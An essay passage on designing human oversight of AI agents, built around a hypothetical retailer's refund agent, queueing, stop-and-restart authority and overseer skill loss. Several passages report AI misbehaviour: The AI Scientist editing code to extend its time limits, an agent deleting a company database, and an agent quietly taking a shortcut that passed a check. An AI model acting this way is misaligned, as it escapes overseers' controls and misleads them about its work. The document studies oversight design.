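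*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts the delay each escalated case causes to the cases behind it, as well as the review itself. For the single regional reviewer, one extra case takes 6 minutes to decide but adds about two hours, in total, to other customers' waits. The agent should therefore escalate less readily when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* finds that reviewers face a similar pressure to hurry, since every extra minute on one case holds up the rest. Hurrying is rational for the queue as a whole, but it means that reviewers look least carefully when they are busiest.

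A slow escalation may come too late to help. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which people can still undo the action. Suppose the retailer sends a refund after ten minutes unless the reviewer objects. With one reviewer per region, 57 percent of cases would wait longer than that for review, compared with 16 percent in the pool. *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action if nobody can look at it in time. The refund desk would then hold the money, which would annoy honest customers but prevent losses to fraud.

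Pooling works because the regions are rarely all busy at once, but a common cause can make them busy together. In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited. Waymo then gave the cars information about the outage so they could act more decisively. A courier's strike could overwhelm a refund pool in the same way, and a single instruction to the agent about that courier would help more than a fifth reviewer.

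### A hospital that stopped pooling

Queueing formulas treat people as interchangeable and assume they work at the same pace whether they share a queue or each have their own. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, tested this in an emergency department in northern California that stopped pooling in August 2008. Until then, patients for its main area waited in a common queue, and a nurse assigned each one to a physician only when a bed became free. Afterwards, the nurse assigned the physician immediately after assessing the patient. Physicians could now see on a screen which waiting patients were theirs, and each had a set of beds to manage.

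The final version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, published in 2015, reports that the average stay fell by 17 percent, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The wait fell by 9 percent, or 4 minutes, although in theory it should have risen. The researchers compared these changes with the trend in another part of the department, which treated minor cases and kept its old system. The 2013 version reported a 10 percent fall in stays, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

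Song and colleagues think that physicians worked faster because they felt responsible for their own queue and had some control over it. Under the old system, a physician who slowed down towards the end of a shift left more of the waiting patients to colleagues. Physicians earned a flat rate per shift under both systems, so they had no financial reason to hurry in either.

The old system was a poor version of pooling, though. The nurse assigned physicians in a fixed rotation, even if the next in line was busy and another was free. A pool's main advantage is that whoever is free takes the next case, and the old system lacked it. Besides giving physicians their own patients, the new system gave them control of their beds. The study is good evidence that ownership can speed people up, but it doesn't show that dedicated queues would beat a well-run pool of refund reviewers.

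*Capacity Pooling in Hospitals* measures a different drawback of pooling. When a ward is full, hospitals often put its patients in another service's beds. At one large academic hospital, these patients stayed 22.8 percent longer than they otherwise would have. The paper attributes this mainly to distance from the home ward, and a mismatch in the nurses' specialization didn't seem to matter. The increase is bigger than the 17 percent that would cancel the refund pool's advantage, although a hospital stay is very different from a six-minute review. The finding about distance also suggests that teaching pooled reviewers about every region might not be enough if they still have to track down a northern clerk by phone.

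The retailer could combine local and pooled review by giving each reviewer one region's queue and letting them take another region's cases only when their own queue is empty. Disputes that depend on a local courier could stay in the region even when a reviewer elsewhere is free, because an outsider would be slow to decide them. Warranty and fraud questions are better suited to a shared specialist, because the specialist's knowledge applies in every region.

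### When an agent hands a customer to a person

The best evidence on handoffs comes from an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). About half of the workers, chosen at random, supervised an AI agent that handled simple, standardized chats, while still handling other chats themselves. The rest worked without the agent. Each of the agent's chats had a designated supervisor, so this was closer to a dedicated queue than to a pool.

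A monitoring algorithm passed a chat to its supervisor if the request was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in first. The researchers compared each type of chat with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

| How the person became involved | Share of the agent's chats | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
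| Algorithm found a technical limit | 44% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm found frustration | 9% | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12% | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Technical handoffs worked well, although the chats took about a fifth longer. Handoffs after a customer became frustrated went badly. They tended to come late in the chat, and supervisors then put in less effort, sending about 9 messages compared with 10 after a technical handoff and doing less to find out what was wrong or suggest a solution. Wang and colleagues think the supervisors saw these customers as a lost cause.

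Some of this difference probably comes from which chats were compared. A chat entered the second group only because the customer was upset, while the similar chats included many calm customers. Some of the upset customers would have given a human a bad rating too. The same problem affects the finding that early intervention by a supervisor does less damage, since supervisors may have picked chats they could still save. Even so, a rule based only on the agent's chance of error would miss these customers, because the agent may be applying the refund policy correctly while the customer gets angrier with every reply.

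How an agent hands over a case also matters. In a survey for *Customer Service Operations* (2026), customers strongly disliked "cold" transfers, which drop them into a new channel without context. In a "warm" transfer, the first agent stays to introduce the problem. The refund agent could do much of this by sending the reviewer the order, the delivery scans and the conversation so far. This would also save time that a pool of reviewers from other regions can't spare.

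Wang and colleagues discuss whether the people who supervise the agent should also serve customers, as they did at Taobao, or whether specialists should supervise it. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but the experiment didn't test this. Combining the jobs did have a benefit. When the agent took over some of their chats, workers paid more attention to the rest, and ratings for those rose by 0.09 points, though ratings for the chats the agent was allowed to handle fell by 0.41.

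Despite the larger fall, the average rating across all chats showed no clear change, because only about 6 percent of chats were simple enough for the agent. If both effects stayed the same size, they would cancel out when the agent handled about 18 percent of chats, and the average rating would fall if it handled more. The refund agent settles more than 90 percent of requests by itself. It should be much better than a 2024 system at talking to customers, but if it isn't, the retailer can't count on better service from its reviewers to make up the difference.

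## Who should be able to stop or overrule an agent?

An escalation happens only if the agent, or software monitoring it, detects that something is wrong. When neither does, a person has to step in without being asked. Suppose a clerk in the north sees that the refund agent is about to pay a customer $300 for a coffee machine the retailer has never sold. Someone could pause that one refund, or try to reverse the payment if the money has already gone. Someone could also replace the agent's decision with a better one, perhaps a refund for a kettle the customer did return, or withdraw the agent from service in all four regions.

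These acts need different information and different speeds:

| Act | What the person must know | How quickly | A sensible holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one refund | That something looks wrong | Before the money leaves | Any clerk in the region |
| Reverse a refund | Everything the agent did, including what it told the customer | Usually within days | The regional reviewer, with finance |
| Replace a decision | The case and the refund policy | While the customer waits | The regional reviewer |
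| Withdraw the agent everywhere | Whether all regions share the fault, and who would do the agent's work | Within minutes or hours | An on-call manager at head office |

A clerk needs to know very little to pause a refund sensibly, so the retailer can give many people that power. Whether to withdraw the agent is much harder to judge. Each region gets 108 requests an hour, and its reviewer can decide only 10. If head office withdraws the agent, the four regions together will fall behind by up to 392 requests an hour, although clerks would get through the easy ones faster.

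### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

Toyota gives every worker on its assembly lines a way to stop production. In the popular version, one worker pulls a cord and the whole factory halts. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that the real procedure is gentler:

1. A worker who notices a problem pulls an overhead cord, which sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light.
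2. The line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", the point where everyone finishes one complete job. This leaves perhaps 5 to 30 seconds.
3. The team leader hurries over and helps. If they fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
4. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position. Only one segment stops, and small buffers of cars, worth at most about 10 minutes in total, keep the next segments supplied.

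Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) says that leaders are supposed to stay free to respond to alarms and to use quiet periods to investigate what caused earlier ones. If a problem is still unsolved, usually after five days, it goes to a group leader, according to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024).

A pull usually takes only a few seconds of a leader's time. Even a real stop affects just one segment, and it comes when nobody is holding a half-fitted part. The worker also doesn't have to be right, because the leader decides whether the problem justifies a stop.

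In *How to Change a Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, John Shook describes the early days of Toyota's joint plant with General Motors in California, which he joined Toyota in 1983 to help set up. Some General Motors managers doubted that the workers, who had a bad reputation, should have the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that the workers would have an obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. An obligation protects a worker who stops the line when nothing is wrong, because that worker is still doing the job correctly.

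Shook contrasts this with a Detroit plant he visited in 1995, where he watched a worker attach the wrong part to a car. The only way to stop the line was a red button about 30 paces away, and pressing it would have shut down the entire line and brought an unfriendly supervisor. The worker did nothing. A regional clerk whose only control over the refund agent is an off switch for the whole company is in much the same position, and will probably not intervene over the coffee machine.

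At the California plant, absenteeism fell from over 20 percent to 2 percent, and quality went from the worst in General Motors to the best within a year, with the same workers. But Toyota had changed the whole management system, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the cord.

Ford later installed similar cords at a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007) found that workers there pulled them twice a week, compared with 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Kentucky, and blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog adds that Ford had created team leaders to answer the pulls, but its finance department then told the plant that the role might be cut if it didn't prove its worth. Fewer problems at the Ford plant almost certainly don't explain a thousandfold difference between two large car factories.

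### Nurses who hesitate to call

Hospitals have tested a similar power in a proper experiment. A rapid response team, or medical emergency team, brings critical care staff to an ordinary ward when a patient is getting worse. A nurse who calls the team may be bypassing the patient's own doctor, although the call itself doesn't stop anything.

*Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reviews an Australian trial that randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. The hospitals with new teams taught staff when to call and printed the criteria on their ID badges. Their staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. Yet they had called for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

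The trial found no clear difference in cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions or unexpected deaths. The combined rate was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial was too small, since detecting the benefit its designers hoped for would have taken more than 100 hospitals. Although the trial is therefore only weak evidence that the teams don't work, it is good evidence that people often don't use a power they have been taught to use.

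Not knowing the criteria explains only part of this. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, includes an Australian study of missed calls. Most staff in that study had recognized that the patient met the criteria, and three-quarters were "quite" or "very" concerned. The most common reason for not calling was a feeling that the ward had things under control. Higher rank doesn't seem to help either. In a Brazilian hospital covered by the same review, physicians made 29 percent of their calls late, compared with 18 percent for nurses. Patients whose calls came late were more likely to die within 30 days.

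Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at an Ontario hospital about calling its response team. The nurses worried that colleagues would think less of them if the patient turned out to be manageable, and that the team might be busy with a sicker patient. Calls could go out over the loudspeaker to the whole hospital. If the doctor had already decided to do nothing, calling felt like going behind the doctor's back. Nurses whom the team had thanked for calling found it easier the next time. Six interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and the interviewer worked on the response team herself, which some of the nurses knew.

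One remedy is to make the call mandatory when set criteria are met. *Emergency critical care* reports a review in which the best results came from mature, dedicated teams that staff were required to call when a patient met the criteria. This is the same kind of obligation as Toyota's. The retailer could tell its clerks to pause every refund for an item that isn't in the order history, however good the explanation sounds, so that nobody has to decide whether a doubt is big enough to bother the reviewer.

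Rapid response systems may also become more effective over time. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* examined patients who died in a surgical department and found that the share with lapses in care, such as late detection or treatment, fell from 40 to 20 to 11 percent as the department's system developed between 2010 and 2019. Other improvements over those years may have contributed to the decline.

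### Many may stop, few may restart

Some organizations let many people stop a process but only a few restart it. They reason that a suspicion is enough to justify stopping, but whoever restarts the process needs to know that the cause of the problem is gone.

Suppose the refund agent has a serious fault, and each of the four regional managers has a 50 percent chance of noticing it on a given day. If any one of them can stop the agent, the chance that someone stops it that day is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent. If all four have to agree, the chance is 6 percent.

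Now suppose the platform team says it has fixed the fault but hasn't, and each of the four managers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly believing it. If any manager can restart the agent, the chance that it goes back into service is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, because only one of them has to be wrong. If only one named person can restart it, the chance is 20 percent. These figures assume the managers judge independently, and the difference shrinks if they all rely on the same reports.

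The rule has drawbacks. If each of the four regional managers makes one false stop every 100 working days, and each stop shuts down all four regions, the retailer has 16 regional shutdowns in that time. It would have four if managers could stop the agent only in their own regions, which is a strong reason to copy Toyota's segments. Restricting restarts also makes false stops last longer. If the one person who can restart the agent goes home at five on Friday, a mistaken stop at half past five lasts the weekend. Toyota avoids this by letting the nearest team leader cancel a pull within seconds. The strict version of the rule is much better suited to withdrawals, where restarting too soon could harm many customers, than to pauses.

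The rule can also fail if people are blamed for stopping the agent. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that a worker who pulls the cord faces a small, immediate discomfort, as a lamp lights up over the station and a supervisor walks over. The harm from keeping quiet comes later and usually falls on somebody else. If the retailer ranks its regions by refunds cleared per hour, a manager who stops the agent drops in the ranking that afternoon. Excluding stopped hours from the ranking would remove that penalty, but it would also give a struggling manager a reason to stop the agent unnecessarily.

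Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment, then marks the case as paid, then emails the customer. If someone shuts it down after the first step, the case still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again when it restarts. One way to avoid this is to let the agent finish its current case but take no new ones.

An ordinary stop, which lets the agent finish its current case, would be the wrong kind if that case is the problem, as it was when the agent at PocketOS deleted the database. The retailer therefore also needs an emergency stop that immediately cuts off the agent's access to payments and leaves people to sort out the unfinished cases. Clerks could use the ordinary stop freely. The emergency stop should produce a list of every case it interrupted.

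### Formal and real authority

A person can hold all these powers and still decide very little. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project, and some of the possible projects would be disastrous. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who knows the facts picks the project he or she prefers. One who doesn't know them can't safely pick at random, so approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests are reasonably close. This gives three outcomes:

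- Superior really decides: E
- Subordinate really decides: (1 − E) × e
- Neither knows enough, and nothing happens: (1 − E) × (1 − e)

Suppose the retailer's governance committee must approve every change to the refund agent. It has time to review only 1 proposal in 10 properly, while the platform team knows the facts about 9 in 10. The committee has formal authority over every proposal but real authority over only 10 percent. The platform team in effect decides 9 in 10 of the rest, or 81 percent of the total, and the remaining 9 percent do not go ahead.

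The committee could hire staff and investigate more, but in the model, a subordinate puts less effort into finding things out when the superior is more likely to overrule the result. If the committee looked into half of all proposals, the platform team might test its own ideas less carefully and wait to hear what the committee thinks. Giving the subordinate formal authority encourages more initiative but takes some control away from the superior, so neither arrangement is always better.

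The same analysis applies to a local user with an "Approve" button. The user is the superior, and the AI agent, which has read the order, the policy and the delivery scans, is the subordinate. When users of Claude Code accept more than nine in ten of its requests, the agent may have most of the real authority, even though the user is close to the work. Being close helps only if it gives the user information that the agent lacks. A clerk who knows that the courier's depot uploads its scans late has real authority over refunds for parcels from that depot, but perhaps over few others.

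The model fits AI agents imperfectly. In it, a superior can sensibly approve a proposal without understanding it only because the subordinate wants roughly the same things. An employee who keeps proposing bad refunds risks losing their reputation or job. An AI agent has no comparable stake, and it may give in to a customer's threat that an employee would ignore. The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is roughly true when a committee refuses to launch a new agent, but withdrawing a running one means someone else must handle those 392 requests an hour.

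### Authority without the means to use it

If a region can switch off the refund agent but can't see what the agent did that morning, it is semi-autonomous in Mumford's terms rather than self-managing.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, lists three things an AI agent's users need before they can intervene: *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, *observation* of its steps in a form they can interpret, and *control*, such as limits on the tools and data it can use. Passi and Singh argue that builders tend to skimp on the first two because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

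A complete log doesn't solve this, because reading it can take too long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a system of five agents had to find which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes half an hour, five times as long as a refund reviewer spends on a case.

A good cue can take only seconds to check. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, agents had to classify the leg movements of walking fruit flies. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. The refund desk could plot the number of refunds for returned goods against the number of parcels arriving at the warehouse. If refunds rise but parcels don't, someone should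 pause payments and investigate.

Cues don't reveal every error. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent was supposed to average the speeds of several flies but used the speed of only one. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

An agent also must not be able to change the controls used to stop it. Passi and Singh recall that when a system called The AI Scientist ran over the time limits its developers had set for its experiments, it tried to edit the code to extend them. The refund agent's off switch should therefore revoke its credentials for the payment system, so that the switch works whatever the agent does.

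The primer recommends that organizations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest its output, and give those people time to do it. Otherwise, those people risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The fieldwork comes from scientists testing agents, not from a company running them, so these recommendations rest on reasoning rather than measured results. They are still hard to dispute, since a clerk who is allowed to pause refunds but must clear 10 cases an hour won't have time to pause many.

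### Waymo takes its cars off the freeways

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped its freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California regulator has no power. The dates are from Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

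Nobody in or near a single car could have made that decision well. After a similar incident in May, a passenger whose car had driven through the cones wrote of feeling "utterly helpless", in a post quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). Even with a working emergency stop, the passenger could have protected only that car, and stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous. The passenger also couldn't have known whether other cars had the same fault. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. When so many cars share one driving system, a fault like this has to be treated as common to all of them until someone proves otherwise.

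Waymo withdrew the cars from only one kind of road. It still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A central stop doesn't have to be total, and a narrow one is easier to order because it disrupts less. The retailer could likewise stop its agent from refunding one product, or from paying by one method, in all four regions.

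Even a justified stop can make some people less safe. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. If its passengers now take human-driven taxis on the freeway instead, some may be at greater risk. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and it is weak evidence about the danger to a road worker standing behind the cones.

Waymo's own record suggests that it shouldn't be the only one with the power to stop its cars. The pause began six days after the construction incident, on the day of the ban. Unlike the regulator, Waymo loses money when its cars are off the road. An organization can reproduce some of the regulator's independence by giving its risk unit, as well as its platform team, the power to withdraw an agent.

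The restart is less reassuring. Waymo had also paused freeway rides nationwide in May, then updated its software and gradually resumed them from late July. By November its cars were driving into construction zones again. The people who decided to restart must have been few and presumably had plenty of data, but they were wrong about the fix. California now requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before the ban ends, and as of late November the company had no final fix.

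In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can check whether a correction works without relying on it. The retailer could do the same with a withdrawn refund agent by letting it propose refunds while clerks make every decision, and the agent wouldn't be ready to return if it proposed paying for another coffee machine.

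## What kind of job is overseeing agents, and can people do it well?

The specialists in Waymo's test cars sit behind the wheel of a car that nearly always drives itself correctly, and they must be ready to take over in the seconds when it doesn't. An organization chart can show that someone holds this job, but not whether anyone could stay alert in it all afternoon. Joint optimization, the sociotechnical rule of designing technology and people's work together, therefore applies to overseers too. Moving an overseer's job from a regional office to head office won't help if the agent has left them a job that nobody can do.

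### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained why such jobs go wrong. She wrote that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator gets an arbitrary set of tasks, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

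Failures are rare, so the operator gets little practice at handling them, which is the hardest part of the job, and skills fade when people don't use them. Anyone who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing, which takes time to work out. Watching doesn't help much, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also warned that the operators of her day still relied on skills they had learned by doing the work by hand, which the next generation would lack. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents, saying that an overseer becomes less prepared to step in as the agent becomes more capable.

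At the refund desk, the agent might concentrate practice in one person instead of eliminating it. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 comes with a doctored receipt. A region that gets 108 requests an hour then sees about four doctored receipts a week. Without the agent, the region would need 11 clerks to decide all the requests, and each would see a doctored receipt every two or three weeks. If the agent refers every such case to a single reviewer, that person sees all four and soon knows more about fake receipts than any clerk did before, while the other ten clerks see none.

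Having a single reviewer works well until that person resigns, or until head office withdraws the agent and all the clerks have to decide refunds again. If four clerks took turns as reviewer, a week at a time, each would still see an average of one doctored receipt a week. But if the agent pays claims with doctored receipts without asking, the clerks get no practice at spotting them and don't know that they need it.

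### What developers do when they oversee agents

Software developers have overseen agents for longer than most other workers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight work:

- *A priori control*: before assigning a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
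- *Co-planning*: they draft a plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the most important lines of code themselves.
- *Real-time monitoring*: they watch the agent work and step in if it goes wrong.
- *Post hoc review*: they check the result and correct it, or ask the agent to.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. They assigned such small tasks that the agent had often finished before watching was worthwhile. When they saw an agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop it, rewrite the request and start again than to correct it mid-task.

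Two of the four forms of oversight happen before the agent starts work, so a reviewer who sees only finished output misses them. One developer dealt only with the results of an agent that another team had set up, and that team probably chose the model too. A refund clerk is in the same position if the platform team writes all the agent's instructions.

Post hoc review was the form developers talked about most, and they found it hard. They hadn't written the code, so they didn't know it well. One compared the experience to reading someone else's handwriting. When an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had also changed something else. They coped by taking shortcuts, all of which have equivalents at the refund desk:

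| Developers' shortcut | At the refund desk | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | Approve a refund because the proposed steps sound right | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passed tests as proof | Assume that a refund is right if the automated rules allowed it | The rules don't cover the case |
| Skim for anything odd | Glance at the name and the amount | The error looks ordinary |
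| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Accept its reading of a warranty the reviewer has never seen | The agent is wrong about the warranty |

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people take it when they are least able to notice an error. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both run on the same model.

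Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody could examine everything. Some developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. But the interviews don't show how many errors developers missed by taking shortcuts, or how common the shortcuts are elsewhere. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents generally handled smaller tasks than they do now.

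### Managing agents takes up more of the day

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows how employees' work changes when agents produce far more. Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for managing agents, which includes monitoring them and building tools to make their activity visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. That is a share of sessions, not working hours, and not all meta-work is oversight. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

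The reading load varies widely between departments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's estimates of how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Someone in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, someone in finance and accounting 43, and someone in engineering and research 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is more than 6 million words, enough to occupy ten full-time readers for every engineer.

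Some employees have responded by delegating part of the management too, having one agent sort the requests that others send them or review another agent's output. Sorting is useful because agents are poor at conveying urgency. One engineer complained that they are like children who ask for help with a juice box in the same tone they would use for a bleeding finger. If the refund agent marks every referral "urgent", the reviewer has to open each case to find the customer who has been waiting since Monday. The retailer could avoid some of this by sorting the queue by refund amount and waiting time instead of relying on the agent's wording.

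Hochstein also notices that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent waiting an hour for an answer does almost no harm if nobody needs its work until tomorrow. A company that measures overseers by how little their agents wait gives the overseers a reason to answer questions before reading them.

Other companies are also changing people's jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, whose managers may prefer to talk about projects that succeeded, but the finding is what joint optimization would predict.

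### Eight tutors and a chat assistant

A person may be able to oversee an agent but find the job so dull that they stop doing it properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory in which overseers need power, knowledge, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job well. A manager can grant the power quickly, and training can provide much of the knowledge, but attention and motivation depend on what the work is like.

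In workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and look there, or to concentrate on borderline answers.

The researchers combined these results with a model of job design developed by Sharon Parker, who had earlier studied machine operators, and Caroline Knight. It describes five qualities of a good job. Applied to oversight, they are:

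- *Stimulating*: the work uses a variety of skills and has a worthwhile purpose.
- *Mastery*: overseers understand the AI and their own role, and find out how well they are doing.
- *Autonomous*: they have some control over how and when they work.
- *Relational*: the work connects them with colleagues and with the people it affects.
- *Tolerable*: the workload is manageable, and their role doesn't conflict with the AI's.

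Faas and colleagues later used these qualities to study a real oversight job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw a chat assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to comment on the assistant's behavior in at least five anonymous conversations a week.

The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive, couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference, and felt cut off from the students. One said the task didn't feel like a tutor's job and was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". The tutors mentioned the task less in their weekly meetings as the term went on.

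In week nine, the researchers changed the tutors' software so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, message the student, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had said, telling it to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them pick the conversations they found most interesting. Sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, seven tutors reported a greater sense of mastery and the other reported no change. But only one rated the work as more relational than before, while the rest rated it the same or lower. The researchers suspect that the sharing feature made tutors more aware of how little contact the job offered.

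All eight tutors still doubted, with good reason, that their work had an impact. Their comments had changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before students saw changes based on it. A better screen design could not have made up for that. No one had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, either. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another, and someone in charge of the course would have had to choose a standard.

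The refund desk could run into both difficulties. If a reviewer reports an ambiguous sentence in the agent's instructions and hears nothing, their next report will probably be shorter, or they won't send one. The platform team could take two minutes to reply that it has rewritten the sentence and expects this to prevent 12 wrong refunds a week. If the team decides against the change, it should explain why, since the reviewer may have misunderstood the policy.

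The study covered eight tutors on one course, too few for reliable statistics, and they had only about three weeks with the new software, at the busiest time of term. It measured how the tutors experienced the work and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Bored tutors probably miss more mistakes, but a tutor who filters for interesting conversations could miss the mistakes in dull ones.

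### Do overseers lose their skills?

Mitchell and her co-authors go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who hand their work to agents look for evidence, doubt claims and reason through problems less often, so they get worse at all three and start approving work they haven't examined. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

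Some of the evidence they cite for this links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and to overreliance. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. They also cite developers' complaints that their own attention wanes, and the interviews with the 17 developers, which come from a study that shares an author with their paper.

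This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A brain scan taken while somebody uses a tool doesn't show that they will do worse without it, and writing an essay is a different task from spotting a wrong refund. People who complain about their attention may be bored, which a break can cure, rather than less skilled. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to measure how well overseers catch errors, then measure the same people again after a year or two of working with agents.

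Working with automation doesn't always make people less skilled. Machine operators who handled their own faults became better at preventing them. Several tutors said they learned something from reading the assistant's conversations, although Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from an AI may come to judge its work by its own standards. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that users with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Losing a little expertise might therefore do little harm to an overseer's ability to direct an agent, but noticing when the agent has failed could depend more on expertise.

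Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Both are reasons why adapting is harder, but they don't prove that people can't do it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which may be a form of adaptation.

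The danger may be greater for people who never had the skills. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of research on the company's staff in 2025, describes a worry that relying on Claude may erode the technical skills needed to supervise it. Anthropic also reported that employees had begun asking Claude first when they had questions they used to ask colleagues, and a senior employee said that junior people came with questions less often. The company is now hiring fewer juniors, who fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is Bainbridge's warning about the next generation, since today's senior engineers learned by doing the kind of work that agents now do.

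New refund clerks used to learn on simple cases, such as unworn coats with receipts, but the agent now handles nearly all of those. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Each clerk could spend one hour of a 40-hour week, or 2.5 percent, deciding 10 refunds before seeing the agent's answers. Comparing the two sets of decisions would also help the retailer assess the agent. This seems worth doing even though the evidence for skill loss is incomplete, because the retailer will need skilled clerks whenever it withdraws the agent.

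### Blame for errors nobody could have caught

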